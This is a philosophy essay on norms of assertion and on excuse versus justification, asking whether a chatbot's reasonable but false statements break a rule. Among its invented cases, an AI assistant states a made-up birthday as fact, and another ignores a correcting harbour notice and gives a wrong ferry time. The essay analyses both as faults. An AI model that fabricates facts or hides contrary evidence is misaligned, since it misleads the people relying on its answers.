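# Excuses and norm violations in reasonable but false AI statements

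## What it means to break a norm of assertion without blame

Chatbots answer most questions in flat declarative sentences, some of which are false. These false statements have quite different causes, though people tend to call them all "hallucinations". A chatbot may make up a date, or it may faithfully repeat an error from an official web page it looked up. In the second case, has the chatbot done something wrong but with an excuse, or has it done nothing wrong?

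Philosophers have argued over the human version of this question since the 1990s. Some hold that a person who says something false on good evidence breaks a rule of speech but has an excuse, while others say she breaks no rule. Understanding either answer requires some idea of what the rule is and of the different ways a person can escape blame.

### The candidate rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case, for example that oranges are citruses or that there is a traffic jam on Brooklyn Bridge. Questions and commands are not assertions, and "I think the shop is shut" commits the speaker to less than "The shop is shut." We will assume for now that a chatbot's plain statements count as assertions, though this is open to dispute.

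A norm of assertion is a rule about the position a speaker must be in to properly state something as fact. A remark can satisfy the norm and still be cruel or badly timed. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who did most to start the modern debate, compares the norm to the rules of chess and holds that someone who has not grasped it, at least implicitly, has not mastered asserting.

Four versions of the rule matter most here. A norm is factive if no false assertion can satisfy it.

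| Norm | The rule | Factive? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth norm | Assert something only if it is true. | Yes |
| Knowledge norm | Assert something only if you know it. | Yes |
| Justified-belief norm | Assert something only if you believe it on good grounds. | No |
| Belief norm | Assert something only if you believe it. | No |

The knowledge norm is factive because nobody can know a falsehood. If the train left at six, nobody knew it would leave at seven, however good their reasons for thinking so. McKinnon (2012) attributes the popularity of factive norms to a widespread conviction among writers on the subject that a false assertion deserves criticism.

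*Epistemic norms of assertion and action* calls truth norms tricky to place on a scale of strength. The difficulty is that a lucky guess satisfies the truth norm, while a careful statement that turns out to be false violates it. Defenders of the norm reply that a demand for evidence follows from the demand for truth, since a speaker who wants to say only true things should have some evidence.

Several proposed norms of assertion are not factive, meaning that a false statement can satisfy them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes two. Jennifer Lackey's requires only that the statement be reasonable for the speaker to believe, whether or not she believes it. E. J. Coffman's requires the speaker to have a belief that would be knowledge if it were true. Other philosophers doubt that one fixed standard covers every conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's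 *Supplement to Assertion* distinguishes two views of this kind. On the first, different norms apply in different settings. On the second, a single norm sets a standard that varies with the setting, so that knowledge is necessary in some conversations and justified belief is enough in others.

The knowledge norm has the most elaborate defence, which rests largely on three observations. First, a listener can answer almost any flat statement with "How do you know?", and the speaker cannot dismiss the question by saying she never claimed to know. Second, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd even though it could easily be true. The knowledge norm explains this, because the speaker denies having the knowledge she needs to assert the first half. Third, many people find it improper to say flatly, before the draw, that a lottery ticket will lose, apparently because the speaker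 does not know this, however long the odds.

These observations are not equally strong evidence. Benton defends the norm in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, but he concedes that even some of its supporters lack strong judgements about lottery tickets, so he puts less weight on those judgements. The absurd sentence about the rain is harder for defenders of rival norms to explain. As Benton points out, a person could be justified in believing that it is raining and also justified in believing that she does not know it, so a norm that requires only justified belief would allow her to assert both. Several defenders of weaker norms have tried to explain the absurdity in some other way.

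These observations can prove only so much about reasonable mistakes, though, because they concern what speakers present themselves as having. A speaker who reasonably but wrongly thinks she knows something presents herself in exactly the same way as one who does know it.

### Five verdicts on a missed airport pickup

A promise can illustrate the different ways a person can be blameless. Ruth promises her friend Imran that she will be at the airport when his plane lands. If she is there when it lands, she has kept her promise, and the question of blame doesn't arise.

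Suppose Ruth has promised to meet Imran when his plane lands, but on the way to the airport she stops to drive an injured cyclist to hospital, and Imran waits two hours. Ruth was right to break her promise, so this is a justified violation. Now suppose instead that she arrives two hours late because the plane landed at seven, but the airport's website listed its arrival time as nine. This time nothing made Imran's wait worthwhile, but the violation is excused because Ruth checked the website before setting out, as a careful person would.

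If Ruth's six-year-old son told Imran on the phone that he would come and fetch him, the boy has an exemption, because he lacks the capacities that someone needs before others can hold him to a promise like that. If Ruth made the promise herself and remembered it, but stayed at home to watch the end of a football match, her violation is blameworthy.

Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) gives the classic statement of the difference between the hospital and the website. A person accused of something can justify the act by admitting it and arguing that it was good or permissible. Or he can excuse it by admitting that it was bad but denying full responsibility for it. In Austin's example, someone has dropped a tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" justifies dropping it, while "there was a wasp" only excuses it.

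Austin adds that few excuses clear anyone completely. If a man has broken a dish, his best defence may be that he was clumsy. Austin also points out that whether an excuse is acceptable depends on what is at stake. A walker can plead inadvertence for treading on a snail, but not for treading on a baby. Similarly, relying on the website, as Ruth did, is good enough for someone meeting a friend but not for the air traffic controller.

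The child's case needs a different distinction, which comes from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson asks what makes people drop their resentment at an injury. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He didn't mean to" change how people see the injury, but they still see the person who caused it as a fully responsible adult. "He's only a child" changes how they see the person. It invites them to stop resenting him altogether and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which he is someone to manage, treat or train rather than quarrel with. Strawson groups "It was the only way" with "He didn't know" because both leave the person's standing as a responsible adult intact, even though "It was the only way" can be a justification in Austin's sense. Austin and Strawson therefore draw different distinctions, and both are needed to reach all five verdicts.

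*Justification as Excuse Plus* (Edwards 2025) gives tighter definitions for criminal law. A person has an excuse, in the narrow sense, if she lived up to what others can reasonably expect of a responsible agent. She has an exemption if those expectations did not apply to her when she acted. A justification requires good conduct and also an actual reason for the act, one that the reasons against it did not defeat. Edwards imagines a man rushing at a woman with a samurai sword, shouting. She has every reason to believe that she must kill him to survive, and she kills him, but he in fact posed no threat to anyone. On Edwards's account she has an excuse but no justification, because a good reason to *believe* that one should act is not in itself a good reason to act.

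That gap causes a lot of confusion in the debate about assertion, where "justified" can describe either a belief or the breaking of a norm. Ruth was justified in believing that the plane would land at nine, but not in being late. In the same way, a speaker can be justified in believing something false without being justified in breaking a norm against saying false things. A justified breach would be more like telling a gunman that there is nobody upstairs. According to *Norms of Assertion*, a chapter by Jonathan Kvanvig, all parties to the controversy accept that a speaker may break the norm when someone's life is at stake. Someone who innocently passes on a misprinted train time has no such justification, so if the norm is factive and she escapes blame, she must have an excuse or an exemption.

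Others draw the line differently from Edwards. Baron's *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) examines whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse, and finds considerable disagreement. Part of it comes from different views about what a justification attaches to. Baron treats "his action was justified" as a claim about the man, which leaves more room for his mistaken evidence to count in his favour. *Excuse, justification and collapse* raises the more general worry that any excuse might be redescribed as a justification that made the conduct permissible, and offers little hope of decisively blocking that move within morality.

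Ruth's case can be redescribed as one in which she has nothing to excuse, because setting off for nine o'clock was the right thing to do given what the website said. Someone who judges her by the plane's actual landing time will say that she broke her promise, while someone who judges her by the information she had may say that she did all she was obliged to do. Much of the disagreement about reasonable but false assertions is similarly between people who agree on the facts but judge the speaker by different standards.

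### Why "excused or blameless?" is a bad question

Ruth is blameless if she turned up, if she was at the hospital, or if she trusted the website, and her son is blameless because he is six. Asking whether a speaker who said something false on good grounds was "excused or blameless" offers no real choice, because a speaker with a full excuse is blameless. A proper question is whether the speaker was blameless because she complied with the norm or because she had an excuse for breaking it.

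Calling a false statement "excused" also implies that the speaker broke a rule, while calling it "blameless" does not. This is because excuses apply only to wrongdoing, as *Situational dependence and blame's arrow* (2024) puts it.

A popular argument against the knowledge norm depends on this ambiguity. Benton reports the argument that a speaker with a justified but false belief speaks blamelessly, and a blameless speaker cannot have violated the norm, so the norm cannot require truth. As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, because someone can break a norm blamelessly, as Ruth did when she was at the hospital and Imran was left waiting. The argument's supporters need to show that the speaker is blameless *because she complied* with the norm.

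But appealing to an excuse doesn't establish a factive norm either. An excuse would explain why the speaker is blameless if she broke the norm, but it doesn't show that she broke it. Defenders of factive norms need independent grounds for thinking that the norm requires truth, such as the observations about "How do you know?" and the rain. They must also explain why the speaker seems to have done well, usually by appealing to secondary propriety, meaning whether she reasonably took herself to be complying with the norm.

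Austin noticed that "blame" has two uses. Blaming someone for breaking a vase can mean disapproving of the breaking or holding that person responsible for it. People respond to the disapproval with a justification and to the charge of responsibility with an excuse. A traveller who missed a boat because of a chatbot's answer may well be blaming the chatbot in both senses.

### Four invented cases

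The four cases that follow are invented. Each involves an AI assistant that can search the web.

In "the wrong timetable", a traveller asks when the last ferry leaves. The assistant opens the ferry operator's official page, which gives 18:40, and answers that it leaves at 18:40. Somebody at the company had mistyped the time, and the ferry actually leaves at 18:10.

In "the lucky timetable", the traveller asks the same thing, but the assistant opens a page that is a year old. The operator has since reissued its timetable and happened to leave the time of the last sailing unchanged, so the assistant's answer is true.

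In "the invented birthday", someone asks an assistant when an obscure local politician was born. The assistant has found no record of the date and has no stored information relevant to it. It still states a day, month and year as fact, and all three are wrong.

In "the ignored warning", the assistant reads on the operator's page that the last ferry leaves at 18:40, and then reads a harbour notice from that morning that correctly gives the time as 18:10. It tells the traveller flatly that the last ferry leaves at 18:40 and does not mention the notice.

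It is easier to see how the norms apply if we imagine a human clerk at a tourist desk in the assistant's place, because we can then put off deciding whether a program has beliefs or is exempt in the way a six-year-old is.

The clerk with the wrong timetable believes what she says, and on good grounds. She therefore satisfies the non-factive norms (belief and justified belief) but breaks the factive ones (truth and knowledge), which is why philosophers argue over this case. Either she complied with the norm of assertion, or she broke it but has an excuse, as Ruth does for relying on the airport website.

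In the lucky timetable case, the clerk's statement is true, so it satisfies the truth norm, but on most views it violates the knowledge norm, because the year-old page was right only by chance. Whether she satisfies the justified-belief norm depends on whether she had any reason to check the date. Edwards gives a similar but more alarming example, in which a doctor performs laser eye surgery believing that the patient has not consented, when in fact the patient has. On the view of justification that Edwards explores, the consent does not give the doctor a justification, because he would have had no excuse if the patient had refused. The clerk is far less at fault, if she is at fault at all, but in both cases the facts turned out well for reasons unrelated to the person's thinking.

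The clerk who makes up a birthday breaks every norm in the table, except perhaps the belief norm, if she has convinced herself that the date is right. "I didn't know" is usually an excuse, but it doesn't excuse her, because her fault was stating a date she didn't know.

The clerk who read the harbour notice may sincerely believe that 18:40 is correct, and like the clerk with the wrong timetable, she can point to an official page. But she had also just read the correct time, and she could have given both times or told the traveller to ring the harbour. Her answer may be what some writers on AI call a negligent falsehood, a statement that was unacceptably likely to be false when it was feasible to recognise this. If she pleads that she wasn't paying attention, she has at best one of Austin's partial excuses, since paying attention to the timetables is most of her job.

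## Primary and secondary propriety

The clerk who passes on the ferry company's misprint breaks both factive norms, yet hardly anyone who heard the whole story would criticise her. *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* explains that philosophers test a proposed norm partly by whether people criticise the speakers who break it, so her case counts against both norms.

The knowledge norm has the same trouble with some true statements. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* gives an example in which Ed comes downstairs and reads eight o'clock from a clock he knows to be generally reliable. The clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. It is eight o'clock, but Ed doesn't know this, because he is right only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper made such cases famous. If Ed shouts up the stairs that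 it's eight o'clock, he breaks the knowledge norm, but again nobody would blame him.

### DeRose's answer

Keith DeRose, who defends the knowledge norm, answered this worry in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Context* (2002). He argues that, for any rule, an assertion has primary propriety if the speaker obeyed the rule and secondary propriety if she reasonably thought she was obeying it. A speaker who said something she didn't know, but "reasonably thought she did know", broke the knowledge norm blamelessly and spoke properly "in some secondary sense".

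On this account, people are right to think well of the clerk, but they are responding to her secondary propriety, which she can have even if she broke the rule. So their approval is no longer evidence against the knowledge norm. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* remarks that DeRose says surprisingly little about the distinction, considering how often other philosophers cite him for it.

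A speaker can have either kind of propriety without the other, which gives four combinations.

| Does she know it? | Does she reasonably take herself to know it? | Primary propriety | Secondary propriety | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A clerk reads the time of the last ferry from a correct, current timetable and repeats it. |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | A clerk remembers the time from her training, but thinks she is guessing and states it as fact anyway. |
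| No | Yes | No | Yes | The clerk with the wrong timetable repeats the misprint. |
| No | No | No | No | A clerk makes up a politician's birthday. |

The clerk who thinks she is guessing belongs in the table only if people can know things without realising it. If they can, she satisfies the knowledge norm. But as far as she can tell, she is risking the traveller's evening on a guess, so her answer lacks secondary propriety, which explains why someone might reasonably object to it.

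What a speaker must reasonably think depends on the norm. Under the truth norm, she has secondary propriety if she reasonably thinks that her statement is true. *Asserting as Commitment to Knowing* (Milić 2015) shows that defenders of the truth norm need this second assessment. If the clerk who invented a birthday had happened to give the right date, she would have satisfied the truth norm, and only her lack of secondary propriety would explain what was wrong with her answer.

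Milić also asks who decides what counts as reasonable. The philosopher Matthew Weiner requires only that the speaker have some reason to think she is complying. Milić finds this too weak, because other people may know that the reason is a bad one. Milić would instead judge the speaker by the standards of competent speakers generally. A clerk who believes that printed timetables always run ten minutes fast has a reason of sorts for subtracting ten minutes, but that reason doesn't make her answer secondarily proper.

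### The four cases under each norm

When we return from the clerk to the AI assistant, some verdicts depend on whether the assistant has beliefs. The table shows which ones.

| Case | Truth norm | Knowledge norm | Justified-belief norm | Belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong timetable | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it, if the assistant has beliefs and the official page gives it good grounds | Keeps it, if the assistant believes what it states |
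| Lucky timetable | Keeps it | Breaks it, on most views, even if the assistant can know things | Keeps it, if the assistant has beliefs and had no reason to check the date | Keeps it, if the assistant believes what it states |
| Invented birthday | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it only if the assistant believes the date it made up |
| Ignored warning | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it, because the harbour notice undermines the grounds | Keeps it, if the assistant believes in the 18:40 sailing |

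If the assistant has beliefs, giving the wrong timetable violates only the factive norms. If it has none, it can't satisfy the belief norm or the justified-belief norm, even when it reads out a correct timetable. Lackey's norm avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require speakers to believe what they say, but it applies only if it makes sense to ask what would be reasonable for an assistant to believe.

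The lucky timetable is the only case where the truth norm and the knowledge norm give different results. The answer is true, so it satisfies the truth norm, but it violates the knowledge norm whether or not assistants can know things, because even an assistant capable of knowledge would have been right here only by luck. Anyone who grades an assistant by checking its answers against the facts is in effect applying the truth norm, and would mark this answer correct.

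Only the justified-belief norm distinguishes the answer based on the wrong timetable from the answer that ignored the warning. This is awkward for defenders of factive norms, because that difference is just what most people would care about. They can use secondary propriety to account for it, since someone who has read only the misprint can reasonably believe she knows the time, while someone who has also read the harbour notice can't.

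### Whether speech has room for two standards

Several philosophers think DeRose's second standard doesn't exist. Pascal Engel compares the speaker to a driver who crosses a yellow line without noticing. The driver's ignorance may excuse him, but he still crossed the line. DeRose can accept all of this, since he also says the speaker broke the rule.

Lackey's objection is harder to answer. She imagines Toby, a quarterback in American football, who loses a contact lens during a game and throws a forward pass after stepping over the line of scrimmage, which is illegal. He reasonably thinks he is still behind the line. Lackey allows that Toby may have an excuse, but she sees no sense in which the pass itself was proper. Weiner replies that it would still be wrong to criticise Toby, and that this is all secondary propriety means. Milić doubts that this reply helps much, because Lackey can say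 that Weiner has only found another name for being reasonable.

*Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* responds with an example from a different sport. Bobby's basketball team is two points down with 20 seconds left, and the other team can hold the ball until time runs out. Bobby deliberately fouls an opponent to stop the clock. The referee penalises him, but anyone who understands the game would have criticised him for *not* committing the foul. So people judge Bobby, as a basketball player, by more than whether he follows the rules.

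Bobby's foul shows that one activity can have two standards, but it doesn't show that a reasonable belief in one's own compliance meets either of them. Bobby knows he is breaking a rule and has a good reason to, like Ruth when she drove the cyclist to hospital, whereas Toby and the clerk don't know they are breaking one.

Igor Douven argues that if people can regularly break a supposed norm without blame, it isn't the actual norm. Suppose a law forbids serving alcohol to anyone under 18, but everybody treats serving 16-year-olds as blameless. The real minimum age would then be 16. *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* replies with the example of unusually cunning 16-year-olds who use fake IDs and facial prosthetics and make casual references to the 1980s. Bar staff who serve them are blameless every time. Still, nobody would change the law to admit them, because it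 is meant to keep alcohol from the immature, and these 16-year-olds are still immature.

This reply works, but it shifts the dispute to the purpose of assertion. If the purpose is to pass on knowledge, a misprint defeats it much as a disguise defeats the drinking law, and the clerk's blamelessness is no reason to relax the norm. Someone who thinks the purpose is to share well-supported opinions will not think the clerk's answer defeated it.

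Christopher Hill and Joshua Schechter also object that a demanding rule with a system of excuses is more complicated than a less demanding rule without one. Defenders of the demanding rule reply that every norm will need an assessment of secondary propriety, because speakers can reasonably but wrongly think they meet whatever condition it sets. Milić argues that a norm of rational belief is an exception if reasonably thinking that a belief is rational is enough to make it rational, since secondary propriety then merely repeats primary propriety. This exception may not hold. A clerk whose employer trained her to rely on year-old timetables might reasonably think that her grounds are good when they aren't.

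### Williamson's derived norms

Williamson's answer in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is similar to DeRose's. He says that knowledge makes an assertion permissible, but that an impermissible assertion can still be reasonable if the speaker's evidence makes it very probable that she knows. He calls assertions that follow this rule "warranted", but *Assertion and Its Many Norms* notes that he does not mean "reasonable" by this, so a speaker can have excellent evidence for an unwarranted assertion, as the clerk with the wrong timetable does.

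Williamson also describes someone who shouts "That is your train" while knowing that she doesn't know it is. It probably is, and the traveller has only moments to catch it. The speaker doesn't believe she is following the knowledge norm, so she lacks DeRose's secondary propriety. Her defence is that something mattered more than the norm, so her violation is justified.

In a later chapter, "Justifications, excuses, and sceptical scenarios", Williamson tries to explain where excuses come from. Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, sets out the account for a knowledge norm of belief and notes that it can also serve the knowledge norm of assertion. It has four steps, which are easiest to follow with promises:

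1. A primary norm sets the standard. For promises it is to keep them, and for assertions, on Williamson's view, it is to assert only what one knows.
2. The primary norm gives rise to a secondary norm, which is to be the sort of person who generally complies with it. If it is bad to break promises, it is also bad to be a promise-breaker by disposition.
3. It also gives rise to a tertiary norm, which is to do what that sort of person would do in the situation at hand. Even a habitual promise-breaker can act like a promise-keeper on a particular afternoon.
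4. Someone who breaks the primary norm but complies with the tertiary norm has an excuse. The excuse is usually much better if she complies with the secondary norm as well.

The derived norms are weaker than the norm they come from. A person without a law-abiding disposition may still never break the law, and in most countries lacking that disposition isn't itself a crime. Despite its name, the secondary norm also differs from DeRose's secondary propriety, because it concerns what kind of speaker someone is rather than what she reasonably thought on one occasion.

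The account works well for the case of the wrong timetable. A clerk disposed to state only what she knew would also read the operator's page and repeat the time, so our clerk has an excuse.

Jessica Brown found a problem with Williamson's account, using an example in which two people have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport. Anna has driven the route many times and allows an hour and a half for a journey that has never taken her more than an hour, but a pile-up gridlocks the town. Bertrand hardly ever drives there. He is busy chatting up a colleague at his work Christmas party, and he convinces himself through wishful thinking that half an hour will be enough. Both form false beliefs about the journey time, but only Anna's seems excusable. Now suppose that Bertrand, like Anna, is generally careful to believe only what he knows. Then his belief is one that a generally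 careful person would form in that situation, because he is such a person and he formed it, so Williamson's account excuses him too.

Williamson concedes in a note that even someone with the right disposition may have a "blip" and do almost anything. To address this, Heil replaces the general disposition with particular ways of coming to know something, such as looking, generalising from many past journeys, or taking the word of a reliable source. The thinker has an excuse only if she was using one of these methods and did what someone disposed to know things by that method would do. Wishful thinking isn't a way of coming to know anything, so Bertrand has no excuse on this account.

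To show that the general disposition is irrelevant, Heil describes a mathematician who mishears people, sees badly and believes whatever he is told, but who is superb at proofs. When a colleague interrupts him, he mixes up two variables without noticing and ends up believing a false theorem. His general gullibility has no bearing on whether he has an excuse for believing the theorem.

In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra raises a different problem. Williamson needs to show that a belief which satisfies only the tertiary norm is merely excused, and his argument relies on beliefs that satisfy the norm but seem unjustified. Dykstra argues that these beliefs satisfy Williamson's rough statement of the norm but not a more careful one, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that satisfying the tertiary norm is enough for justification.

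Heil's repair makes this challenge more pressing. Bertrand's belief seemed to satisfy the tertiary norm and yet be unjustified, so it could have served as evidence that satisfying the norm doesn't make a belief justified. After the repair, the belief no longer satisfies the norm. The people who still satisfy it, such as Anna and the clerk with the wrong timetable, are the ones opponents of factive norms consider justified.

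### Whether secondary propriety is an excuse

Littlejohn writes in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* that the distinction between primary and secondary propriety seems in effect to be the distinction between justification and excuse. If so, the difference is mostly terminological. Jason Stanley and John Hawthorne, who defend a knowledge norm for action, also speak of excuses where DeRose speaks of secondary propriety. But DeRose never makes the link himself, as *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* observes, and there are good reasons not to make it for him.

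Some excuses, such as Williamson's example of being distraught with grief, have nothing to do with secondary propriety. A grieving clerk who blurts out the wrong time may have an excuse even if she never reasonably believed she knew the time. Conversely, the clerk who reads from a correct timetable has secondary propriety but needs no excuse, because she hasn't broken the norm. So it is safer to say that secondary propriety can supply an excuse when a speaker has broken the norm.

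Stanley and Hawthorne's condition is also easier to meet than DeRose's. They would excuse a speaker who "cannot be expected to know" that she doesn't know. That could include someone who has never considered whether she knows, whereas DeRose requires the speaker to have reasonably thought that she knew.

### Falsity as strict liability

Factive norms can seem unfair to someone like the clerk, who did everything anyone could ask of her. Milić answers by separating two meanings of "correct". His example is Amy, who looks out of the window one December morning, sees white flakes falling and tells her family that it is snowing, but the flakes are artificial snow that a film crew is spraying from the roof. Her assertion is correct on what Milić calls the reasonabilist view, because it was reasonable on the evidence she had, but incorrect on the objectivist view, simply because it is false.

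Milić compares the objectivist view to strict liability, under which a person can be legally responsible for harm without being at fault. Examples include harm from explosives and wild animals. The owner of an escaped tiger may have to pay for the harm it causes, no matter how good the cage was.

The comparison helps with a question that *Assertion and Its Many Norms* raises against Williamson. He says that a speaker cheats if she asserts something she knows she doesn't know, but this doesn't explain why anyone should criticise a speaker who breaks the rule unknowingly. An objectivist can reply that nobody needs to criticise the speaker, because "incorrect" describes how her assertion relates to the facts, whatever one thinks of her conduct.

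Milić's main evidence for the objectivist view is that people take back false statements. If Amy found out about the film crew, she would normally withdraw what she had said, though no one would fault her for having said it. This shows that falsity matters even when the speaker is blameless, but a reasonabilist can explain the retraction too. Once Amy knows about the film crew, she no longer has good grounds for saying that it is snowing, so she can't stand by her statement. Milić accepts that retracting is a separate speech act with its own norms, so a duty to take a statement back doesn't show that making it broke a rule. On either view, an assistant that learned of the misprint while the traveller was still in the conversation ought to correct the time.

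Kvanvig objects that a theory with two standards can't guide speakers, because when one standard forbids an assertion and the other excuses it, a speaker who asks for advice gets two answers. But people don't give both answers when they advise someone. A colleague who knew about the misprint and overheard the clerk would tell her not to say 18:40, and wouldn't add that she would be blameless if she did. Milić suggests that without such a colleague, the clerk can ask herself whether she knows the time, state it if she honestly thinks she does, and take it back if it turns out to be wrong.

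### Gerken's objections

In 2011 the philosopher Mikkel Gerken raised two objections, which *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* sets out in detail. He was writing about a knowledge norm for action, but asserting something is an action, so his examples easily apply to assertion too.

A small child sees a realistic fake apple on the table and says, "There's an apple." She doesn't know that there is one, so she breaks the knowledge norm, but nobody would criticise her. To have secondary propriety, she must reasonably take herself to know that there is an apple. Gerken argues that a young enough child can't, because she lacks the concepts for thinking about her own knowledge. He points out that small children fail the false-belief test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that people can believe things that aren't so. He thinks a good explanation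 is that they don't yet have the concept of belief.

The other objection is that appealing to excuses in the child's case would be ad hoc. DeRose's condition doesn't cover her, so his account gives no reason to excuse her. If defenders of the knowledge norm excuse her anyway, their only reason so far is that the norm would otherwise give the wrong verdict.

One reply is to weaken the condition so that the child need not *think* she knows, as long as her evidence would support thinking so. Gerken answers that people usually excuse someone because she did something commendable in unlucky circumstances, and she deserves no credit for evidence that merely happens to be available to her.

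Williamson's derived norms support a better reply, though he didn't design them for this purpose. The child looks at the table and says what she sees. She does what a person would do in her place if they were disposed to state only what they knew, and she can do it without thinking about knowledge. Williamson also doesn't claim that every excuse has this form, so a single case outside his account wouldn't refute it. But Gerken could fairly ask how anyone can use an account with no necessary conditions to decide which speakers to excuse.

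Someone can also do what a careful person would do without deserving credit for it. Suppose Bill has promised you money. You and Mary are perfectly disguised as each other, and he hands the money to Mary. A promise-keeper would have made the same mistake, but Bill had forgotten about promises altogether and just felt like giving her some money. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* rules out such flukes by requiring the person to have exercised a real cognitive ability, such as good eyesight.

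An AI assistant is in some ways like the child. It can obviously report a timetable, but it is much less clear that it can believe that it knows anything. DeRose's condition would require it to have a view about its own knowledge and good grounds for that view, so adding "I'm certain" to its answers wouldn't be enough.

Some of the less demanding conditions would excuse too much. Stanley and Hawthorne's condition would excuse an assistant if nobody could expect it to detect its own ignorance, but it would excuse a station departure board for the same reason. The condition about available evidence would require only that the assistant had opened a page that supported its answer. An assistant could meet this condition by opening the ferry operator's page, ignoring it, and stating 18:40 because many ferries leave at about that time.

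Williamson's tertiary norm concerns conduct, so people could check compliance by watching what the assistant did. The assistant would have to do what a careful speaker would do, such as finding the operator's current timetable and reporting the time accurately. An assistant that always repeats its top search result could have Bill's kind of luck, because that result will sometimes be the official page. The secondary norm would require a good record over many questions, and an assistant that regularly invented birthdays would fail it.

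Heil's version would be less strict about the birthdays. The assistant's excuse would depend on whether it reliably gets times right when it reads them from official pages, and whether it was doing that when it answered the traveller. An assistant that was very unreliable about the birthdays of obscure politicians could meet both conditions, just as the gullible mathematician keeps his excuse for the false theorem.

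## Whether a reasonable false assertion needs an excuse

The discussion of excuses so far assumes that the clerk who repeats a misprint has broken a rule, but several philosophers deny this. Jennifer Lackey and Igor Douven think speakers like her need no excuse. Jessica Brown and Jonathan Kvanvig add that such speakers don't seem to owe anyone an apology, which would be odd if they had broken a rule.

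Schechter (2017), in *No Need for Excuses*, also rejects the knowledge norm, but he thinks these points are weak objections to it. Not every breach of a rule calls for an apology, and someone with a good excuse usually owes none. He agrees with Lackey and Douven that the speakers need no excuse, but he thinks people's intuitions are too unclear to establish this without an argument.

Apologies are also poor evidence because people say "sorry" to express regret as well as to admit fault. A clerk who heard that the traveller had missed his boat would probably say it, but a stranger on the quay might too.

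### Schechter's argument

Schechter's own argument starts from the idea that "blameless" is too weak as praise. Jones, like Ed, has just read the right time from a stopped clock, so he doesn't know that it is 2:05 when someone asks him the time. According to Schechter, Jones ought to say "2:05", which is more than being blameless for saying it, and people could fairly criticise him if he kept it to himself for no reason.

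Smith's case is closer to the clerk's, because his answer is false. He knows his neighbourhood well, and a passer-by asks him the fastest way to Thayer Street. He tells her to turn right on Benefit Street and left on Waterman Street, unaware that a water main problem has closed Benefit Street. Schechter thinks that Smith, too, ought to answer as he does.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Jones and Smith ought to answer as they do.
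2. They ought to do so just as strongly as they would if they had knowledge.
3. If they have an excuse for breaking the knowledge norm, it must fit a general account of norms and excuses, and not be a special kind invented for assertion.
4. No general account of excuses explains why they ought to answer, at full strength.
5. So there is reason to doubt that they break a norm and have an excuse, and therefore reason to reject the knowledge norm.

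To support the second premise, Schechter introduces twin Jones, who is in the same situation as Jones except that his clock works. Twin Jones knows the time and Jones doesn't, but the pressure on each of them to answer seems equal.

Schechter also has Smith give the same directions on three days. On Monday the route is clear and Smith knows it is the fastest. On Tuesday Benefit Street is closed, and on Wednesday it is open again. A different passer-by asks each day, and Schechter thinks that refusing to help would be equally bad each time. He suggests spacing the days months apart if someone objects that Smith doesn't know the route even on Monday, because the street might easily have been closed.

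The fourth premise mainly targets Williamson's derived norms, which excuse a speaker who does what someone disposed to comply with the knowledge norm would do. The knowledge norm never requires anyone to speak, so the norms derived from it don't either. Schechter tries to fix this by adding a general norm of helpfulness. Jones should then do what a helpful person who asserts only what she knows would do, which is to say "2:05". But derived norms are usually weaker than the norm they come from, as Williamson accepts. Jones's duty to answer would therefore be weaker than twin Jones's, whereas Schechter thinks the two duties are equally strong.

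### Testing the premises

The first premise means something different in the two cases. Jones's answer is true, so it complies with the truth norm and is a problem only for the knowledge norm. Only Smith's case bears on whether a false assertion can be proper, and it is less obvious that Smith ought to send someone down a closed street. A neighbour who knew about the water main would say that Smith ought to suggest another route. The neighbour uses "ought" for what would be best given the facts, while Schechter seems to use it for what makes sense given what Smith knows.

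Smith and Jones also have more options than giving an unqualified answer or refusing to help. Jones could say "My clock says 2:05", which he knows to be true. So a duty to help doesn't have to be a duty to assert something he doesn't know. But Schechter says his argument needs only the claim that answering is a good thing for Jones to do. That is plausible for Jones. For Smith on Tuesday, it again depends on whether "good" takes the water main into account.

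The second premise has a similar weakness. If Smith shrugged and walked off, he would be exactly as unhelpful on Tuesday as on Monday and would deserve the same criticism. But his silence would keep the passer-by from learning the fastest route on Monday and spare her a walk to a barrier on Tuesday.

Suppose Ruth, who arrived late at the airport, makes Imran the same promise on another day, when the website is right about the landing time. As far as she can tell, she has equally strong reason on both days to arrive at nine, but she keeps her promise only on the day the website is right. So a person can have equally strong reason, given their evidence, to act in each of two cases, even though they comply with the norm in only one.

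Defenders of the knowledge norm can also deny that one account must explain everything. But Schechter warns against using a separate norm, such as politeness or helpfulness, to explain why Jones should speak. He points out that politeness wouldn't be enough, because "I'm very sorry, I cannot help" is perfectly polite. He also imagines a stranger who is frantically stopping people to ask if they have a watch, but who hasn't asked Jones. It would still be good for Jones to tell him the time.

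But helpfulness explains both of these cases, and defenders of the knowledge norm need it anyway to explain why twin Jones should speak, since the norm doesn't require him to speak either. They still face a difficulty. In Jones's case the knowledge norm forbids what helpfulness recommends, yet his reason to speak doesn't seem any weaker, even though one might expect the conflict to weaken it. Defenders can say that a norm Jones can't tell he is breaking doesn't affect what he should do *given his evidence*, just as the plane's real landing time didn't affect when Ruth should have set out.

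Schechter's argument doesn't refute factive norms, but it does limit what excuses can explain, because having an excuse doesn't give a speaker a reason to speak. Ruth's case supports factive norms only if assertion is like promising, in that someone can take care and still violate the norm because of the facts. Everyone accepts this about promises, but whether it is true of assertion is the question in dispute.

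### Criticism without blame

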